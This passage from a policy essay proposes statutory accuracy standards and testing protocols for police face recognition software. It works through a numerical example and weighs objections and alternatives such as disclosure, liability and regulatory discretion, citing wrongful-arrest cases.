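5. **Use the confidence bound.** The lower bound of the true positive rate has to reach the pass mark, and the upper bound of the false positive rate has to stay within its limit.
6. **Count failures.** An image that the software can't process should count as a miss if the person is in the database.

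A new clause might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature should base its own on a pilot and on how many false leads its examiners can check.

> (a) Police may search an image with face recognition software only if the Division has approved that version for that type of image.
>
> (b) The types are custody photographs, daylight camera images and night-time camera images, as defined in the Division's published protocol.
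>
> (c) For each type, an independent laboratory shall search a database at least 90 percent as large as the largest one police will use.
>
> (d) At one operating threshold, the software shall report the right person first in at least 98 percent of searches with custody photographs, 95 percent with daylight images and 90 percent with night-time images. An image the software cannot process counts as a miss. The software shall report somebody in at most 1 percent of searches for people not in the database.
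>
> (e) Every demographic group listed in the protocol shall meet the limits in (d). No group's error rate shall be more than twice the overall rate, unless the group's rate is below a quarter of the permitted rate.
>
> (f) One-sided 95 percent confidence bounds, calculated by the Wilson method, shall meet the limits in (d), both overall and for each group.
>
> (g) Approval covers only the tested build, settings and threshold, and police shall use no others. Approval ends when any of these changes or after twelve months, whichever comes first.

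#### One set of scores under both texts

Suppose a laboratory tests a program with 20,000 searches for each type of image. Half the searches are for people in the database and half are for people who are not, and each half has equal numbers from four demographic groups. The misses are spread evenly across the groups. With no threshold, the program ranks the right person first in 99.4 percent of searches with custody photographs. At the threshold the supplier has chosen for police, the results are as follows.

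| Type of image | Right person found | Lower bound | Pass mark | Searches with a false match | Upper bound | False matches in the worst group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody photographs | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Approved |
| Daylight camera images | 96.1% | 95.8% | 95% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% | Refused |
| Night-time camera images | 83.0% | 82.4% | 90% | 2.6% | 2.9% | Not needed | Refused |

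Under the old text, the 99.4 percent score met the numerical requirement. The supplier could argue that the differences between groups were minimal, and if the state agreed, police could use the program for all fourteen authorised purposes with any kind of image.

Under the new text, police may use the program only with custody photographs. On night-time images, it misses too many people and reports matches for too many people who are not in the database. On daylight images, it meets both overall limits but fails for one group. In that group, it reports a match in 45 of 2,500 searches for people who are not in the database. That rate, 1.8 percent, is above the absolute limit and more than twice the overall rate of 0.7 percent.

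The supplier could raise the threshold to reduce those false matches, but the program would then find fewer people. It has only 0.8 points to spare on daylight images and 0.7 on custody photographs, and the same threshold applies to both.

### What the wording can't do alone

Even the best clause fails if the supplier can influence the test, repeat it in private or change the product afterwards. The agency therefore needs a protocol that covers at least the following matters.

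The agency should publish the image types, groups, number of searches and scoring rules before any supplier submits a program. Each supplier should state its program version and threshold before the laboratory starts testing. If the laboratory later finds a fault in the test, such as images labeled with the wrong names, it should correct the fault for every supplier and publish the scores from before and after the correction.

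A supplier should register each attempt in advance, and an attempt with no reported result should count as a failure. Otherwise the supplier could avoid a failure by abandoning a run that was going badly. Disclosure alone doesn't remove the advantage of trying repeatedly, so the agency should also make each new attempt harder to pass. It could allow a 2.5 percent risk of a false pass on the first attempt and halve that risk on each later one. The total risk then stays below 5 percent however many versions the supplier tries, provided each attempt uses fresh images.

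When a FIDO laboratory tests software that normally runs on remote servers, the supplier provides it in a self-contained package. Only the laboratory can access the package during the test, and the supplier may not receive or keep the test images. A police test could work the same way. This would be harder to arrange for a large language model, because developers guard their models closely and usually let testers reach them only through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record the questions.

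Suppliers update software often, and requiring a full test after every small repair would discourage useful repairs. The agency could let a supplier fix the user interface without a new test, but require one for any change to the algorithm, the threshold or the way the software prepares images. The laboratory, not the supplier, should decide which kind of change it is.

**Checks in actual use.** The ACLU of Florida objects that laboratory tests can't reproduce police searches, because a laboratory won't have a particular force's database or the full range of its poor-quality images. This is a good reason to test the software in use as well. An inspector could add photographs of consenting volunteers to a force's database and submit searches for them among the ordinary ones, without telling the examiners which they were. In 400 such searches, software that finds 98 percent of people should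 miss about eight. If it finds only 90 percent in that force's images, it should miss about 40, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Civil Rights Implications of FRT* (2024) makes the same criticism of laboratory results and points to the Department of Homeland Security's testing as a promising model. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission recommended "biannual" tests of deployed systems. A statute should avoid that word because readers could take it to mean either twice a year or every two years.

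Virginia's statute still used the old name of NIST's test in March 2026. A clause can address this by letting the agency name a successor in a public notice that explains how the new test differs. If the test closes without a successor, existing approvals could continue for up to a year while the agency arranges another test, but the agency should grant no new approvals.

A test can also become too easy. *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms' results on the mature one-to-one benchmarks are converging, and that suppliers now compete more on demographic differences, difficult images and performance in use. If nine-tenths of the submitted products pass a condition for two years in a row, the law should require the agency to review that condition, but not to raise the pass mark automatically, because the products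 may have become good enough. In its review, the agency should check whether police have started to search kinds of image that the test leaves out.

### Objections to strict rules

#### They may block useful systems

In April 2023, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 233 of 503 one-to-one algorithms exceeded 99 percent accuracy when comparing carefully posed pictures with visa photographs. None did so when comparing unposed pictures with photographs from a kiosk. A rule requiring 99 percent in both conditions would have banned all 503.

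Approval by image type avoids most of this harm, since police can still use a program that fails on night-time images to search custody photographs. But the program in the example finds 83 percent of people in night-time images, and in a kidnapping that may be far better than having no lead. A legislature could allow an exception for immediate danger to life, with a warning on the result and a report afterwards. Lieu's bill has emergency exceptions to its court order requirement but none to its accuracy rule, so police could not use an untested system even in an emergency.

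#### They may reward short test lists

When a product has to pass every listed condition, each addition to the list can only hurt the supplier, so all suppliers have a reason to keep the list short. The redrafted clause changes that incentive by barring police from searching any type of image that isn't on the list. A supplier that wants to sell software for drone footage therefore has to ask the agency to add a test for it.

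Suppliers would still want broad categories that include many easy images. The agency can counter this by drawing its test images in the same proportions as in the searches that police record, and by reporting results for the darkest and smallest images separately.

#### They may punish bad luck

Suppose the software misses 0.6 percent of genuine matches in every group, so NIST's 25 percent rule sets the limit at 0.75 percent. A laboratory that runs 1,000 comparisons for a group will see six misses on average, but about one time in four it will see eight or more by chance, which exceeds the limit. With five groups, the software has roughly a 77 percent chance of failing in at least one, if the results are independent. With 10,000 comparisons per group, the chance of wrongly failing in any one group falls below 3 percent.

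Confidence bounds make good products even more likely to fail small tests. The FIDO rules use the upper bound of an 80 percent interval, which is more lenient than the redrafted clause. According to the rules, suppliers aim well below the permitted error rate because results vary from one test to the next. In 2023 the Biometrics Security iTC, a technical group, asked NIST to require its limit of one false match in 10,000 "with adequate confidence level". NIST's final text refers to an international testing standard but does not add those words. Meeting that request at 95 percent confidence would have taken about 30,000 independent comparisons even for software that made no false matches, and NIST applies the limit to every group.

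#### They may favour large firms

Large tests are expensive, and big suppliers can afford more of them. The FIDO programme partly addresses this by offering a cheaper basic certificate for components, which small firms can afford. It requires 25 test subjects instead of 245, and the laboratory checks only that the software wrongly accepts at most 1 percent of impostors. The supplier must declare that the true rate is at most one in 10,000, a hundred times lower than the laboratory has verified. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" might not realise how much of the assurance came from the seller.

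For police software, it would be better for the state to pay for the test images. Collecting thousands of night-time pictures of known people from every group is the expensive part, but one collection can serve every supplier, and running another program on it costs little. The Policing Project similarly argues that a single state or federal agency should organise simulated police searches with volunteers, because individual police forces can't afford them. Lieu's bill would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work from 2026 to 2029. Small suppliers would still find yearly retesting a burden, and charging them a lower fee would be fairer than lowering the pass mark for them.

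### Rules without a pass mark

A legislature could also rely on disclosure, liability or a regulator's judgement instead of setting a numerical threshold. These can address harms that an accuracy test can't. In 2020, police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded and partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, and says police arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes the same failure in Florida, where police treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

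The redrafted clause might have kept the picture of Gatlin out of the search, if its protocol excluded faces that were mostly covered, but it would not have stopped officers from arresting someone on a match alone. Requiring a person to check each match only partly solves that problem. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its errors on difficult cases, where a reviewer may be unable to correct them.

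Disclosure is the least burdensome of the three. Under Lieu's bill, police who used face recognition to try to identify someone they had arrested would have to give that person the search image, any changes they had made to it, the full ranked list of candidates and the system's accuracy reports. A defence lawyer who learned that the client had ranked seventh, or that an officer had edited the picture, could use that to challenge the identification. But the information arrives after the arrest, and it helps only people whose lawyers have time to use it.

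Liability gives police and suppliers a reason to look for problems that no legislator thought of. The bill would let people sue for at least $50,000 per violation over searches that broke its rules, and would bar courts from admitting the results as evidence. Officers who relied in good faith on a court order or a statute would have a complete defence. But liability is a poor substitute for testing in advance. A person has to discover that the police used the software, and Gatlin needed two years to clear his name. Liability also works better with a pass mark, because a court can decide much more easily whether a force used an unapproved version than whether 96 percent accuracy was careless.

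A regulator's judgement is the most flexible option. An official who can refuse any system that isn't accurate enough can consider a new kind of camera, or an odd pattern of errors, without waiting for an amendment. But suppliers can't tell in advance what will pass, and they will lobby the official case by case. If the official sees a popular product's score before deciding what "sufficiently high" means, the standard may become whatever that product achieved. The legislature can prevent this by making the regulator publish its thresholds and reasons before it opens any results, which amounts to setting a pass mark.
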